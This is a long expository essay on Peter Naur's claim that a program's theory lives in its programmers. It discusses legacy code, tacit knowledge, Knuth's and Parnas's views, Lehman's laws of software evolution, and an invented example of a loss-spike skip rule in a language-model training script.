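# Programming as theory building, and what code is worth without its authors

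## What a codebase contains, and three ways of using it

A codebase is the body of files that programmers write and maintain to produce a piece of software. Its core is source code, which is text in a programming language. It also contains tests, settings, instructions for assembling the finished program and, usually, a record of the changes programmers have made. Codebases often become separated from their authors when staff resign, volunteers lose interest, one company buys another or, occasionally, someone steals the files. People have disputed how much the new holder then has since at least 1985, when the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the text of a program matters less than its programmers' understanding of it.

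### Source code and what surrounds it

Consider an invented example. A laboratory trains language models with a script, a short program that an engineer starts by hand and that then runs for weeks. The script feeds the model text in batches. For each batch it computes the model's error, which engineers call the loss: a number that is high when the model predicts the next word badly. Then it adjusts the model a little, so that the next prediction will be better. One rule in the script is two lines long:

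```
if loss > 12.0:
    continue
```

Whenever the error is above 12, this Python code skips to the next batch without adjusting the model.

The laboratory and the number are fictional, but the problem occurs in real training. The error sometimes jumps in the middle of a healthy run, which engineers call a loss spike. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 of these spikes during training. The team went back to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that had set it off. Fixed limits are another option. Optax, a public training library, has a function that skips any update above a size the user chooses.

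A processor cannot execute source code directly, so a build turns what engineers write into a form that the machine can run. (Python does most of this translation as the program runs, so a Python script needs little building of its own.) O'Reilly's *Build Systems and Build Philosophy*, a chapter from a book on software engineering at Google, requires a correct build to give any developer on any machine the same result, provided that the source files and other inputs are the same. Those other inputs are hard to keep the same because they include the program's dependencies, which are pieces of other people's software that it calls on, and these have dependencies in turn. The training script would need a library for the mathematics of neural networks, the library would need the chip maker's software, and a wrong version anywhere in the chain can stop the script from starting.

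Configuration means the values a program reads when it starts, such as the location of the data, the number of chips to use and the size of each adjustment. If the authors had put the 12 in a configuration file, a newcomer would find it faster but wouldn't understand it any better.

Tests are small programs that run parts of the codebase and compare the results with the expected ones. A test of the skip rule might supply a batch with an error of 50 and check that the model stays the same, then supply a batch with an error of 3 and check that the model changes. In *Working Effectively With Legacy Code*, Michael Feathers (2002) advised programmers who inherit code without tests to write some before restructuring the code or adding to it, and to treat its existing behaviour as correct. Such tests show when an edit has changed the program's behaviour, but not whether the old behaviour was right,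 a question Feathers left for later.

### What comes with a copy

Most teams keep their code under version control, a system that records changes to files over time. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which is a set of edits with an author, a date and a short message. The repository stores the files and the commits. Git's *About Version Control* explains that this record lets a programmer return to an earlier version, compare versions, and see who last changed a line that is causing a problem. Git is a distributed system, so everyone who copies a repository gets its full history as well as the current files. A person who copies the laboratory's repository can therefore probably find out who wrote the 12 and on what day. The message on that commit might contain the reason, or it might contain only a brief note such as "fix training".

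A copy of a Git repository may not contain every revision. A programmer can make a shallow copy, which leaves out older revisions, as O'Reilly's *Creating a Local Copy of an Existing Repository* describes. Since Git separates committing a change from publishing it, a copy of the shared repository also does not include commits that are still only on someone's laptop.

The larger gaps are things that nobody put in the repository. Lawyers for free software (software whose licence lets anyone study, change and share it) have had to define what a full handover includes. The GNU Project's *GNU General Public License version 3* requires all the source code needed to generate, install, run and modify the program, including the scripts that control those activities. It exempts system libraries, on the assumption that the recipient can get them elsewhere. Moglen and Choudhary (2014), in *Software Freedom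 Law Center Guide to GPL Compliance*, add that source code is no use for study or modification if the recipient cannot build it.

AI systems need a longer list. The Open Source Initiative, which keeps a widely used definition of open source, holds that anyone who wants to modify such a system needs three things: enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system; the complete code, including the settings the developers used; and the parameters, the learned numbers that make up the model. An ordinary codebase contains only the code and perhaps the settings. It also leaves out most of what happened when people used it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, notes that a training run which engineers stop and resume many times has two histories: the chain of segments that led to the final model, and the branches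 the team abandoned. Whoever chose the 12 may have done so after seeing one of those branches fail.

### What the authors knew

Design rationale usually means the reasons why a piece of code is as it is, including the alternatives its authors rejected. The limit of 12 has several possible explanations. The author may have wanted a round number safely above the error of an untrained model. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has an error of ln 50,000, or about 10.8, so every training run starts near there. With a limit below that, the script would skip the first batch, leave the model unchanged, and skip every later batch for the same reason. Or the author may have seen the error spike above 12, or copied the rule from another project. The two lines of code would look the same in every case, so a good engineer could reconstruct the arithmetic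 and still not know whether the author had it in mind.

Real code leaves the same sort of gap. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer*, a file from a public codebase for training language models, contains a more refined rule. It skips an update when the loss, or the size of the proposed adjustment, is more than 6 standard deviations above its average over the previous 128 steps. The file doesn't explain the 6 or the 128, but a patient reader can work out that together they limit how long the loss check can block updates if the loss jumps to a new level and stays there. Each high loss remains in the 128-step window after the skip, raising the average and widening the spread, so the check can block at most four updates in a row before the fifth goes through. With a window of 1,024 steps, which someone might choose to get a smoother average, the maximum would be 28.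 The code doesn't show whether this limit is a deliberate safeguard or an accident that nobody has noticed.

Teams do sometimes write their reasons down. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes another open model, explains that the developers let narrow spikes pass but went back to an earlier checkpoint after wide ones, because they had seen wide spikes hurt performance on later tasks.

A recorded reason can also be mistaken. PaLM's developers found that replaying the batch that had triggered a spike did not consistently bring the spike back, as *ZClip* (2025) notes. This gave them grounds to doubt the natural reason for a skip rule, that some batches are bad and cause the spikes. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested skipping on a small model. They skipped every batch whose loss was more than 7 standard deviations from its recent average and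 restored an earlier state of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model. The spikes came back later. They suspect an instability in the model and optimizer, which skipping data does not fix. Their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and they raised the learning rate to provoke spikes, so the result may not carry over to a run like PaLM's. Still, a successor who recovers the reason for the 12 may find that it was a bad one, which would justify deleting the rule.

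Tacit knowledge is broader than rationale. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi and covers whatever a person uses but has not written down, or could not fully write down. The arithmetic behind the 12 would fit in a one-line comment, and someone simply neglected to write it. But an engineer who can tell from a glance at a jagged error curve that a spike will pass by itself may have no rule to write down.

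When enough of this has gone missing, programmers speak of legacy code. In the common meaning, legacy code is code still in use that its present holders find hard to change safely, usually because they did not write it. Manning's *About this Book*, the introduction to a programming book, gives the literal sense as code that someone else wrote and you are now responsible for. Feathers has a narrower definition, code without tests, and age and authorship play no part in it; people are writing legacy code right now, he remarks, maybe on your project. He reasons that most of the fear in changing a large codebase is fear of breaking something without noticing, and that good tests remove it. Many programmers have adopted his definition. Others resist, as in Ayende's *Legacy code with really good tests is still legacy code*, and for code whose authors have left, the resisters seem to have the better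 of it: the skip rule could have flawless tests and the 12 would be just as obscure. (Authors are not immune. Just Software Solutions' *Review of Working Effectively With Legacy Code by Michael C. Feathers* (2006) observes that six months on another project is enough to forget the details of one's own code.)

### Running, modifying and extending

Running code means executing it as it stands. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* separates the freedom to run a program from the freedom to study and change it, and says the second requires source code. A stranger who wants to run the training script needs suitable chips, the right versions of the dependencies, the configuration and the data. Gathering these may be expensive, but it takes very little insight. The skip rule will keep working even if the stranger doesn't know it exists. In Feathers's account, legacy code in general likewise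 does no harm until someone has to change it.

To modify code is to make a specified change without breaking the rest. The edit itself can be trivial, such as replacing the 12 with a 9. The hard part is finding out what else has changed as a result. SICPers' *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, a programmer's notes on the book that Feathers later wrote under the same title, asks of any change whether the programmer can be confident of discovering its ramifications. He admits to discarding some changes because checking them would take more effort than they were worth. With a limit of 9, the test described earlier still passes, because 50 is above the limit and 3 is below it. But the next training run makes no progress, because it starts at 10.8, which is above the limit. This failure at least wastes little time, because the engineers will see a flat error curve within minutes.

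Raising the limit to 20 is more dangerous because the run will look normal. Another file in the codebase may rely on the skips. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes such a system, used to train the Ling models. When it detects a spike, it skips the update, mixes the skipped data back into later batches at random, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists. In a codebase like that, a new threshold changes the order in which the model sees its data and possibly how fast it learns. Someone new to the codebase couldn't tell this from the two lines alone.

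Extending code means continuing to add capabilities that its authors did not foresee, without ruining its structure. Software licences do not separate extending from modifying, and there is no sharp border between the two. They differ mostly in how long the work continues. Engineers at Google sometimes describe software engineering as "programming integrated over time", and a holder who extends a codebase has to work with the accumulated changes.

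Suppose the laboratory's successors want to cover more languages and enlarge the vocabulary from 50,000 entries to 250,000. They edit a different file and have no reason to think about spikes. But ln 250,000 is about 12.4, so the new model starts above the limit of 12, and the script skips every batch. Once they have traced the fault, they can get the run going by raising the limit to 14 or exempting the first thousand steps. Removing the rule might be better, since Chen and colleagues found that learnable scaling factors in certain layers, which many current models have, greatly reduce the kind of brief spike that such rules target. To choose well, the successors have to know what the rule was for. If they guess, the next people to open the file will find a limit of 14, or an exemption for the first thousand steps, as unexplained as the original 12, and each later addition will have to work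 around more such lines.

Running a program thus depends mainly on material that a holder can copy or buy, modifying it on some way of detecting damage, and extending it on understanding the reasons behind the code. Losing the authors may not affect extending first and running last. Reasons can sometimes be worked out from the code, as with the arithmetic behind the 12, and a program that nobody touches can stop running when the software beneath it changes. Evidence is needed to determine which of the three uses survive the loss of the authors, for how long, and at what cost.

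## Naur's argument that the program is in the programmers' heads

Peter Naur presented the argument in a keynote address in Copenhagen on 28 August 1984 and published it as *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how the program deals with some part of the world, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He wanted this view to replace the common one that programmers produce texts much as a factory produces goods. He counted later changes to a program as part of programming, since the activities that programs serve keep changing, and he based most of his argument on the difficulty of making such changes. He still held this view in 2011, when he told an interviewer that developing a program is about building up an understanding and not about creating program text (*Adding Methodological Testing to Naur's Anti-formalism*,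 2012).

### A compiler and a monitoring system

Naur relied on two cases that he knew first-hand or had heard about from people directly involved. One concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a particular kind of computer. A team he calls group A had written a compiler for a language L, and it worked very well. Group B needed a compiler for a slightly larger language, L + M, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's. Under a contract between the groups, group A agreed to provide personal advice and full documentation, including annotated program text and much written discussion of the design.

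Group B sent its proposals for handling the extensions to group A for review. In several major cases, group A found that the proposals did not use facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B had instead planned patches that would have destroyed the structure's power and simplicity. The members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. With this help, group B got the compiler it wanted.

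Other programmers in group B's organisation later took over the new compiler and worked on it without group A. After about ten years, a member of group A found out what had become of it. The original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions of many kinds had made it entirely ineffective. (Another computer scientist, David Parnas, later gave a general account of the damage people do when they change programs they don't understand.)

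Naur gives no technical details, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the compiler keeps a table of arithmetic operators and the machine instruction each one needs, and M adds an operator for remainders. Someone who understands the compiler adds a row to the table. Someone who doesn't writes a special check into the part of the compiler that reads expressions. Both versions translate every program correctly, so nobody could distinguish them by testing their output. The difference matters when someone moves the compiler to a third computer and has to replace the machine instructions, because the special check isn't in the table with the others. After forty additions made as special checks, the table would still exist but would cover only the original operators.

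The other case is a large real-time system for monitoring industrial production. The producer adapted it to each customer's sensors and displays, and each installation ran to about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's installation and fault-finding programmers had worked on the system full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. To diagnose faults, they relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and they couldn't think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who looked after particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the producer's staff, but they regularly ran into difficulties. The producer's programmers traced these to an inadequate understanding of the existing documentation and resolved them easily.

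Naur concluded that, at least for certain kinds of large programs, continued adaptation and correction depend on knowledge held by a group of programmers who are closely and continuously connected with the program. Later in the paper he drops this restriction and writes about programs in general.

### Ryle's notion of a theory

Naur borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to describe this knowledge. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A clock keeps good time and a trained seal performs its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call either of them intelligent. Intelligent people apply standards to their own performance by noticing and correcting their mistakes and learning from the example of others.

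Ryle was attacking the idea that people act intelligently by first consulting rules and then carrying them out, which he thought led to an infinite regress. A chess player who wants to follow a maxim must pick one that suits the position, and she can pick well or badly. If picking well means consulting another rule, she has to pick that rule well too, and so on. Applying the maxim raises the same problem, because a maxim is general and a position is particular. At some point she must be able to choose and apply a maxim without consulting another rule. Ryle remarks that a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by endorsing Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

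A theory, in Ryle's broad sense, is what someone has after working something out. A person who has measured a floor and worked out which way the carpet will fit has a theory, even though it isn't a scientific one. Having a theory means being prepared to state it and use it. Someone who has mastered Euclid can solve new problems with the theorems and answer objections, as well as recite them.

Naur's short version is that a person with a theory knows how to do certain things and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. He adds a point from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. To have Newton's theory of mechanics it isn't enough to know that force equals mass times acceleration. One must also see how the law applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise further cases. Naur holds that nobody can reduce likenesses of this kind to criteria, any more than the likenesses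 between faces, tunes or tastes of wine. (He later turned against philosophers in general. His *Antiphilosophical Dictionary*, which came out in English in 2001, includes Ryle among those whose claims about mental life he found to have no empirical support. The argument about programs therefore needs to stand without Ryle's authority.)

### What programmers know beyond the documents

According to Naur, programmers who have the theory of a program know more than the documentation contains in at least three ways. First, they can explain how the program maps onto the world, including what each part of the text corresponds to and where, if anywhere, the text deals with a given activity. Second, they can say why each part is as it is. They may justify it with design rules or estimates, but the justification ultimately rests on the programmer's own judgement, because someone had to decide that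 those rules were relevant. Third, they can respond constructively when someone wants the program to do something new.

For example, an engineer who has the theory of the invented training script, which skips any batch whose loss is above 12, knows that this loss is the model's error on a single batch. She also knows why the limit is 12. When a colleague proposes a larger vocabulary, she thinks of the skip rule, although the proposal does not mention it. A comment beside the rule could have given the reason for the limit, but the colleague might never have read it.

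The whole argument then runs roughly as follows.

1. People will want to change any program that they use.
2. A good change fits the program's design, and programmers find it by seeing how the new demand resembles what the program already does.
3. No rules or criteria can capture that resemblance.
4. So no document can express the programmers' theory, which exists only in people.
5. Newcomers acquire the theory only by working closely with people who have it.
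6. Once all those people have gone, nobody can restore the theory from the text and its documentation.

Almost everyone accepts that programs need changes, but designers can try to avoid some of them by building in flexibility, such as settings for circumstances that might arise. Naur replies that somebody has to design, test and describe every such setting, and that it is useful only if the expected circumstances arise. He also argues that being able to edit text easily doesn't make changes cheap, because typing is a small part of the cost. He compares this to altering a building, which owners often find more expensive than demolishing and replacing it.

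The importance of making changes fit the program's design is more open to dispute. In *Holding A Theory*, codepoetics reports, and dislikes, a common opinion in the software industry that clumsy changes don't matter as long as the product does its commercial job. This seems reasonable for a program that its owner will retire in a year. But group B's successors may well have met every immediate demand on the compiler during the ten years in which they ruined its structure. Naur notes that programmers can usually make a given change in many correct ways, and that only someone with the theory can see which ones extend the design and which are patches stuck onto it.

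### Life, death and revival

Naur describes a program's history in terms of life, death and revival. A program is alive while a team that possesses its theory remains in control of it, and it dies when that team dissolves. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. A new team revives the program by rebuilding its theory.

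Even running a program may depend somewhat on people. Wyssusek (2007), in *A Philosophical Re-Appraisal of Peter Naur's Notion of "Programming as Theory Building"*, argues that a system's users also need a theory of it, because they have to relate its logic to their own work. After its programmers left, a program could remain useful to users who still understood it, or it could keep running with nobody left who understood its results.

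A living program can pass to new people, but only slowly. Naur says newcomers have to work alongside those who already have the theory, doing the job under guidance, as a pupil learns a musical instrument. *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) applies the idea to whole teams and describes a "shared living theory" that supports what the members can do together. A team can therefore lose part of the theory whenever a member leaves, long before the team dissolves.

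Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a dead program's theory merely from its documentation. He argues that an organisation with a dead program should normally discard the text and let the new team solve the problem afresh. He thinks this is more likely to produce a viable program, at no higher cost and possibly a lower one. He reasons that a programmer who has to fit a theory to someone else's text will feel torn between loyalty to that text, including its obscurities, and the different theory they are forming themselves.

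He gives no figures for either course, and the programmer and writer Joel Spolsky later argued strongly against rewriting. In the invented laboratory, a new team that wrote its own training script might produce something tidier, but it would have to find out about loss spikes for itself. The people who wrote an old program often learned such things with difficulty, and some of what they learned survives in the code even where the explanation is lost.

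### Whether the theory is merely unwritten

Donald Knuth, who wrote the typesetting program TeX, accepted that programming is theory building but not that revival is impossible. In a passage quoted in Miller's *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs*, he calls the impossibility an unproved assertion and says that improved methods of documentation can communicate everything programmers need to maintain and modify a program.

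How much of a theory people could write down depends on what kind of tacit knowledge it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins distinguishes relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. According to Chicago Reference's description of his book on the subject, relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone put in the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do although we can't describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge depends on social and cultural judgements that vary with context, so nobody can turn it into general instructions.

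The reason for the 12 is relational, as are many other reasons why code is written the way it is, and Knuth's objection succeeds for these. Somatic knowledge has little to do with programming, although defenders of the incommunicable theory often take their examples from it (Miller uses a juggler, and CodeUtopia's *Reading The Concept of Mind from a Software Engineering perspective* (2026) uses someone learning to ride a bicycle). Collective knowledge is a more serious obstacle. A programmer needs some acquaintance with factories and the people in them to judge which false alarms the staff will put up with, and no manual could settle every case in advance. But another engineer from the same industry could bring much of that acquaintance to a monitoring system whose code she had never seen. If so, the knowledge that leaves with the original programmers is largely relational, the kind they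 could have written down.

Knowledge that the authors could have written down but didn't is no help to their successors. Authors also don't always know what to write. For example, to leave a warning about the skip rule in the file that sets the vocabulary, someone would have had to foresee that a successor would enlarge the vocabulary.

Miller argues on different grounds that no document, however thorough, can contain the theory. Having a theory means being able to do things with it, such as changing the program or answering questions about it, and a document is not an ability. CodeUtopia, which admits to speculating about what Naur meant, similarly suggests that newcomers could recover facts from the code but not the know-how, because a full set of instructions would need rules for selecting rules, more rules for selecting those, and so on.

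Both seem right about what documents contain, but people learn to cook with the help of cookery books, which don't contain the ability to cook either. Ryle says that a person can deliver a theory "by word of mouth or in writing", and that an intelligent recipient comes to have the theory. His regress argument applies to spoken words as much as to written ones. If words could not help to pass on a theory, group A's advice would have been useless to group B. That advice succeeded where the documentation had failed because the members of group A looked at a particular proposal and pointed to the facility it had missed. Similarly, codepoetics says that group B had the same information as group A but did not know which parts mattered for the task. Better documents might have led group B to those parts.

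The best defence of Naur here relies on practice. People who learn to cook from a book also cook, and they can taste when a dish has gone wrong. Programmers working alone on an inherited program can also practise by changing the code and running it, and they can often see when they have broken something. But a patch that works and spoils the design produces no error message, and in group B's case, group A had to point out the problem. Solitary practice should therefore teach people to modify a program more reliably than to extend one.

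### What the two cases can prove

Other explanations would fit both cases. Group A was judging departures from its own design, and the news of the compiler's decay came through one of its members. Ten years of additions might have blurred the structure even with group A in charge, since Naur admits that similar problems are likely when an evolving team keeps a program continuously alive. In the monitoring case, the producer's programmers had years of full-time experience, which could account for their advantage whether or not they had a theory that resists writing. Naur measured none of this. In the same paper he complains that nobody has properly studied whether programming methods work, and says that such a study would need controlled experiments, a standard that his own cases don't meet. (Researchers have since run experiments on documentation.)

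Wyssusek defends this use of evidence. Naur concentrated on unexpected situations, such as faults and new demands, and Wyssusek connects this with Karl Popper's doctrine that science advances by refuting claims. One case is enough to refute a general claim, and group B is a counterexample to the claim that full documentation is always enough for a motivated and competent team. But two failures can't show that documentation is never enough.

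In both cases the documents seem to have contained what their readers needed, which is also awkward for Naur. Group B's documentation discussed the neglected facilities at length, and the people who ran the monitoring system had misunderstood documentation that already existed. This is good evidence that people can have a document and fail to use it, but weak evidence for a theory that "could not conceivably be expressed". Group B was still designing its extensions at the time, and Naur doesn't say how long it had studied the compiler or whether its proposals improved as the work went on.

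Naur did see what better evidence would require. He criticised a study of a large commercial system with 500 programmers because it described in detail how changes were distributed across the program, but did not suggest that a change might depend on who made it or how long that person had worked there. Researchers can now use version-control records to investigate this.

### Whether likeness is beyond rules

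An important claim in Naur's argument is that no rules capture the resemblance between an old demand and a new one. If such rules existed, a departing team could write them out for its successors. Naur supports the claim mainly by comparison with faces, tunes and wine. Faces were a convincing example in 1984, but a phone can now recognise its owner's face by running a program, which is a set of rules. Evidently, a mechanical procedure can make some judgements for which nobody can state the criteria.

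Still, a person couldn't use these rules as instructions. They are largely numbers that a computer derived from a great many pictures, and nobody could learn to recognise a friend by reading them. Ryle's regress concerns people who consult statements before they act, and it doesn't rule out a mechanism underlying what they do. So the claim holds only in a narrower form, that a team can't write down its sense of likeness as a list of criteria and give it to the next team. This narrower claim is the one that matters when code changes hands. The stronger claim that the theory is inextricably bound to human beings does not follow, and *Knowledge as Code* (2026), written with coding agents in mind, claims the opposite.

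If people can't learn to recognize similarity from criteria, they may still learn it from examples. Physics students learn to see a pendulum as a case of Newton's law by working through solved problems, many of them in textbooks. Naur similarly says that programmers' theories depend to a large extent on knowing model solutions to typical problems. A record of thirty earlier demands and the changes the original team made to meet them would be a set of model solutions for that one program. The commits in a repository are a rough version of such a record, but they also include the team's mistakes, usually unlabeled. A newcomer to group B's compiler after ten years would have found far more patches than good examples.

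### Recovering a theory and building another

Naur does not quite stick to his claim that revival from documentation is strictly impossible. A few lines later he calls revival at best costly, which implies that it can be done, and warns that the resulting theory may differ from the authors' and contain discrepancies with the program text. In between, he remarks that entirely dead programs will rarely need reviving, because an organisation would hardly assign the work to people with no knowledge of the original theory. One could therefore read him as saying that revival is impossible for people without that knowledge and costly for those who have some.

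But his remark about a theory that differs from the original suggests another way to reconcile the two statements. Programmers can't recover the authors' theory, but with a lot of work they can build a different one that fits the text well enough to work with. This reading makes better sense of the paper, though Naur never draws the distinction and uses "revival" for both.

Later philosophical readings support the distinction. Barn and Clark quote the philosopher James Moor, who wrote in 1978 that people can group a program's instructions in different ways and so get different theories from it. They add that Naur would seem to rule out multiple theories. This overlooks his own remark about revival, though he does treat the original theory as the one that counts. Wyssusek reads Naur through hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. Each team's background shapes what it finds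 in the program, so two teams are unlikely to arrive at identical theories. None of this implies that the later theory must be worse.

(The word "theory" itself causes some of the confusion. Barn and Clark want to put theories at the centre of software development, but define a theory as a set of statements about a system, which is what Naur denied that it could be. Loomes, in *Programming, Theories and Science*, recalls that in the quarrels of the 1980s both sides appealed to theories. Those who wanted mathematical methods throughout meant the bedrock of science, and those who thought that important systems involved people too complex to formalise meant something that people develop in their minds.)

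A successor usually needs a theory of the program that works, which need not be the authors' own. A successor can explain how the program maps onto the world, and find a good place for a new feature, without knowing the authors' private thoughts. Knowing why each part is as it is doesn't require those thoughts either, although it sounds like a question about the authors, because Naur asks only that the programmer be able to support the text with "a justification of some sort". The arithmetic behind the 12 justifies the limit no matter who worked it out, and a successor who has worked it out can predict what will happen when the vocabulary grows.

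The original programmers' reasons are hard to replace when they rest on a fact that the code doesn't reveal. For example, a laboratory may have once lost a week of training to a fault that one odd-looking line now prevents. A new team could form a coherent theory in which that line does nothing, delete it, and lose another week to the same fault. We would have to study real programs, rather than argue about the nature of knowledge, to learn how often this happens and how long a team takes to build a theory good enough to avoid most such accidents.

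### A tiny program, a specified one and a complete archive

Some extreme cases help to show which parts of the argument hold. Here is a complete program for deciding whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

A Python leap-year test accepts years that divide by 4, except for century years that don't divide by 400. Anyone who can read Python and knows the calendar can rebuild the theory of this program in a minute, without having met its author. So some programs can be revived from their text alone. Naur did something similar himself. In 1993, almost forty years after Alan Turing's death, he published a study of Turing's universal machine, a program that Turing had set out on paper in the 1930s. Naur found several programming errors in the machine.

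The leap-year program is easy to revive because it deals with public facts that the reader already knows. Its small size alone would not be enough, since the skip rule also has two lines and the reason for it is lost. If the leap-year function accepted 1900 as a leap year, which it was not, a stranger could see the discrepancy but couldn't tell whether the author had made a mistake or had needed to match dates already stored by an older program.

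Authors could try to leave a full specification, a document that says exactly what the program must do, but Knuth (1989), in *The Errors of TEX*, describes how hard it is to write one. In the summer of 1977 he gave two graduate students what he thought was a reasonably complete specification of his typesetting language and left for China. They got about 15 per cent of the language working. When he began to write the program himself in September, he found loose ends that required important decisions every 15 minutes or so. He thought that in the students' position, unable to reach the author, he would have given up in despair. Even with him available, they would have needed hundreds of meetings. This experience is somewhat at odds with his confidence in documentation, although people who inherit a finished program are better off than his students were, because the code has already settled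 such questions.

If a specification were complete, a new team could modify the program fairly safely by checking every change against it, without knowing the authors' theory. But the specification would not protect the program's structure. A compiler is closer to being fully specified than most large programs are, since the definition of the language determines what it must do. Yet Naur's complaint about group B's patches was that they would have spoiled the compiler's design, and he doesn't say that they would have translated anything wrongly. A specification also doesn't cover demands that nobody foresaw. Knuth's log of ten years of changes to TeX has more than 850 entries, some of which record new abilities that he added because users had brought him problems the existing program could not handle well.

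Finally, an archive of every discussion the authors ever had would contain most of the relational knowledge, including the reason for the 12. Ryle compares building a theory to making a path, and explaining a finished theory to strolling along it. Ordinary documentation mostly explains the finished theory, but the archive would also show how the authors built it, including their false starts and the alternatives they rejected.

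But people seldom discuss what they all take for granted, so some of the theory would be missing even from this archive. The rest would be there, but a successor enlarging the vocabulary would have to think of searching for the loss limit, and that would take some of the understanding she hoped to get from the archive. She could instead read everything from the beginning, and with enough time she might well arrive at a theory close to the authors'. But a large team talks a great deal in ten years, so all that reading would long delay the new vocabulary.

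## Long records of how software ages

Naur had one report about the state of one compiler after ten years. Researchers with access to a large system's change records can follow its ageing month by month, and a few had started doing so before his lecture. These records contain detailed information about the code but little about the people who worked on it, so they support firmer conclusions about how software ages than about what happens when its authors leave.

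### Lehman's laws

In 1969 Meir Lehman, a researcher at IBM, studied how the company could make its programming more effective. IBM kept the study confidential and took little notice of it. Lehman later used figures on successive releases of OS/360, an IBM operating system, to formulate what he called laws of software evolution. He had three in 1974 and eight by 1996, and *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) traces how he reworded them. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, put maintenance at some 70 per cent of American spending on programs in 1977, so a lot of money depended on the subject.

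The laws apply only to what Lehman called E-type programs, which deal with human activities or some other part of the real world. He contrasted them with programs derived from a fixed specification, such as the leap-year function, which needs no further work once it is right. Naur's production-monitoring system is E-type because factories change. Users also think of new things they want from such a program once they start using it, so even one that does everything its designers intended will attract demands for change.

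Three of the laws are relevant to code that changes hands. Under the law of continuing change, people must keep adapting an E-type program or its users will find it less and less satisfactory. Under the law of increasing complexity, changes make the program more complex and harder to change, unless somebody works to keep the complexity down. Lehman revised the law of conservation of familiarity more heavily than these two. In 1980 he thought that the amount of change per release stayed constant on average, because developers and users have to relearn the program after a big release, so smaller ones follow. By 1996 he claimed that the need to stay familiar with a program limits how fast it can grow. In both versions the limit comes from what people understand about the program, as it does for Naur, but Lehman had in mind people who stay and must keep up. In another paper, Lehman (1980) cautioned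 that these are not laws of nature, since programs change only when people change them.

Open-source projects later gave researchers much more data for testing Lehman's laws. Some have records of every change over more than 15 years. In *Studying the laws of software evolution in a long-lived FLOSS project*, Gonzalez-Barahona, Robles and colleagues (2013) compared the laws with the history of one such project, the software library glibc.

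Every open-source study in the survey by Herraiz and colleagues supports the law of continuing change. In one of them, Neamtiu (2011), which covered 705 releases of nine programs, only this law and a related one about continuing growth held for all nine. The agreement is partly a matter of definition, because Herraiz and colleagues do not count a program that has stopped evolving as E-type, so an abandoned project cannot refute the law.

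Most of the same studies contradict the law of increasing complexity. The usual test is growth, because a program should grow more and more slowly if each change makes the next one harder. In 2000 Godfrey and Tu found that Linux, the open-source operating-system kernel, was growing faster and faster. In 2010 Israeli and Feitelson reported that its growth had since become linear and that the average complexity of its functions was falling. Herraiz and colleagues conclude that changes do not seem to get harder, but they do not declare the law false.

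There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. The average fell because developers kept adding small functions, which lowers the average without simplifying the existing code. Ten functions with a complexity of 20 have an average of 20. Adding ninety with a complexity of 2 lowers the average to 3.8, but the original ten are still as difficult as before. Growth is also a poor guide to how hard the code is to change, because a project can grow quickly by attracting more programmers. And Lehman's law makes an exception for programs whose complexity somebody works to keep down, as the maintainers of a healthy project presumably do. Even if the law is false for Linux, it could still hold for code whose new holders don't know which structure to protect.

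Studies have given conservation of familiarity little more support. Israeli and Feitelson found it in the minor releases of Linux but not in the major ones, and most other open-source studies rejected it. These tests, too, mostly used the size of the code, and none measured how familiar anyone was with it.

A growth curve can hide the loss of a project's developers. Koch fitted curves to 8,621 projects on the hosting site SourceForge, and most grew steadily or at a declining rate, as Lehman would have predicted. But two-thirds of them had a single developer, and the site was known for abandoned projects. When a lone developer loses interest, the curve flattens as it would if the code had become too complex to extend.

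An older comparison gives better evidence that a program's condition depends on more than its age. In a 1988 doctoral thesis, Pirzada followed three branches of the Unix operating system: the original research version, Berkeley's academic version and a commercial one. Only the commercial branch's development slowed as Lehman's laws predict, and Pirzada blamed commercial pressure for the damage to its structure.

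### Neglect and ignorant surgery

In his conference talk *Software Aging*, David Parnas (1994) proposed two causes of ageing. A program's owners may fail to update it as users' expectations rise, or the people who update it may damage it because they don't understand its design. Parnas called such changes "ignorant surgery".

According to Parnas, the designer of a program usually has a simple concept in mind, and programmers who know it can find the sections that a change affects. Programmers who don't know the concept will make changes that break it, and readers then have to know both the original rules and the exceptions to them. After many such changes nobody understands the program, because the original designers no longer do and the people who made the changes never did.

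That last step matters for Naur's argument, which treats the original team as the authority on its program for as long as its members are available. If Parnas is right, they lose that authority as other people change the program. If a company lets strangers alter a program for ten years and then rehires its authors, they may still recognise the old structure, as group A's member did in the ruined compiler, but they will have to study the additions like anyone else.

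Both causes can arise while a program's authors are still on the team. Owners can neglect a program even when its whole team is available, and a large team always includes people who know little about the part they are changing. Departures do make ignorant surgery more likely. Parnas relied on experience and gave no measurements. He thought that even good design and documentation could only slow ageing, since designers can prepare only for the changes they foresee.

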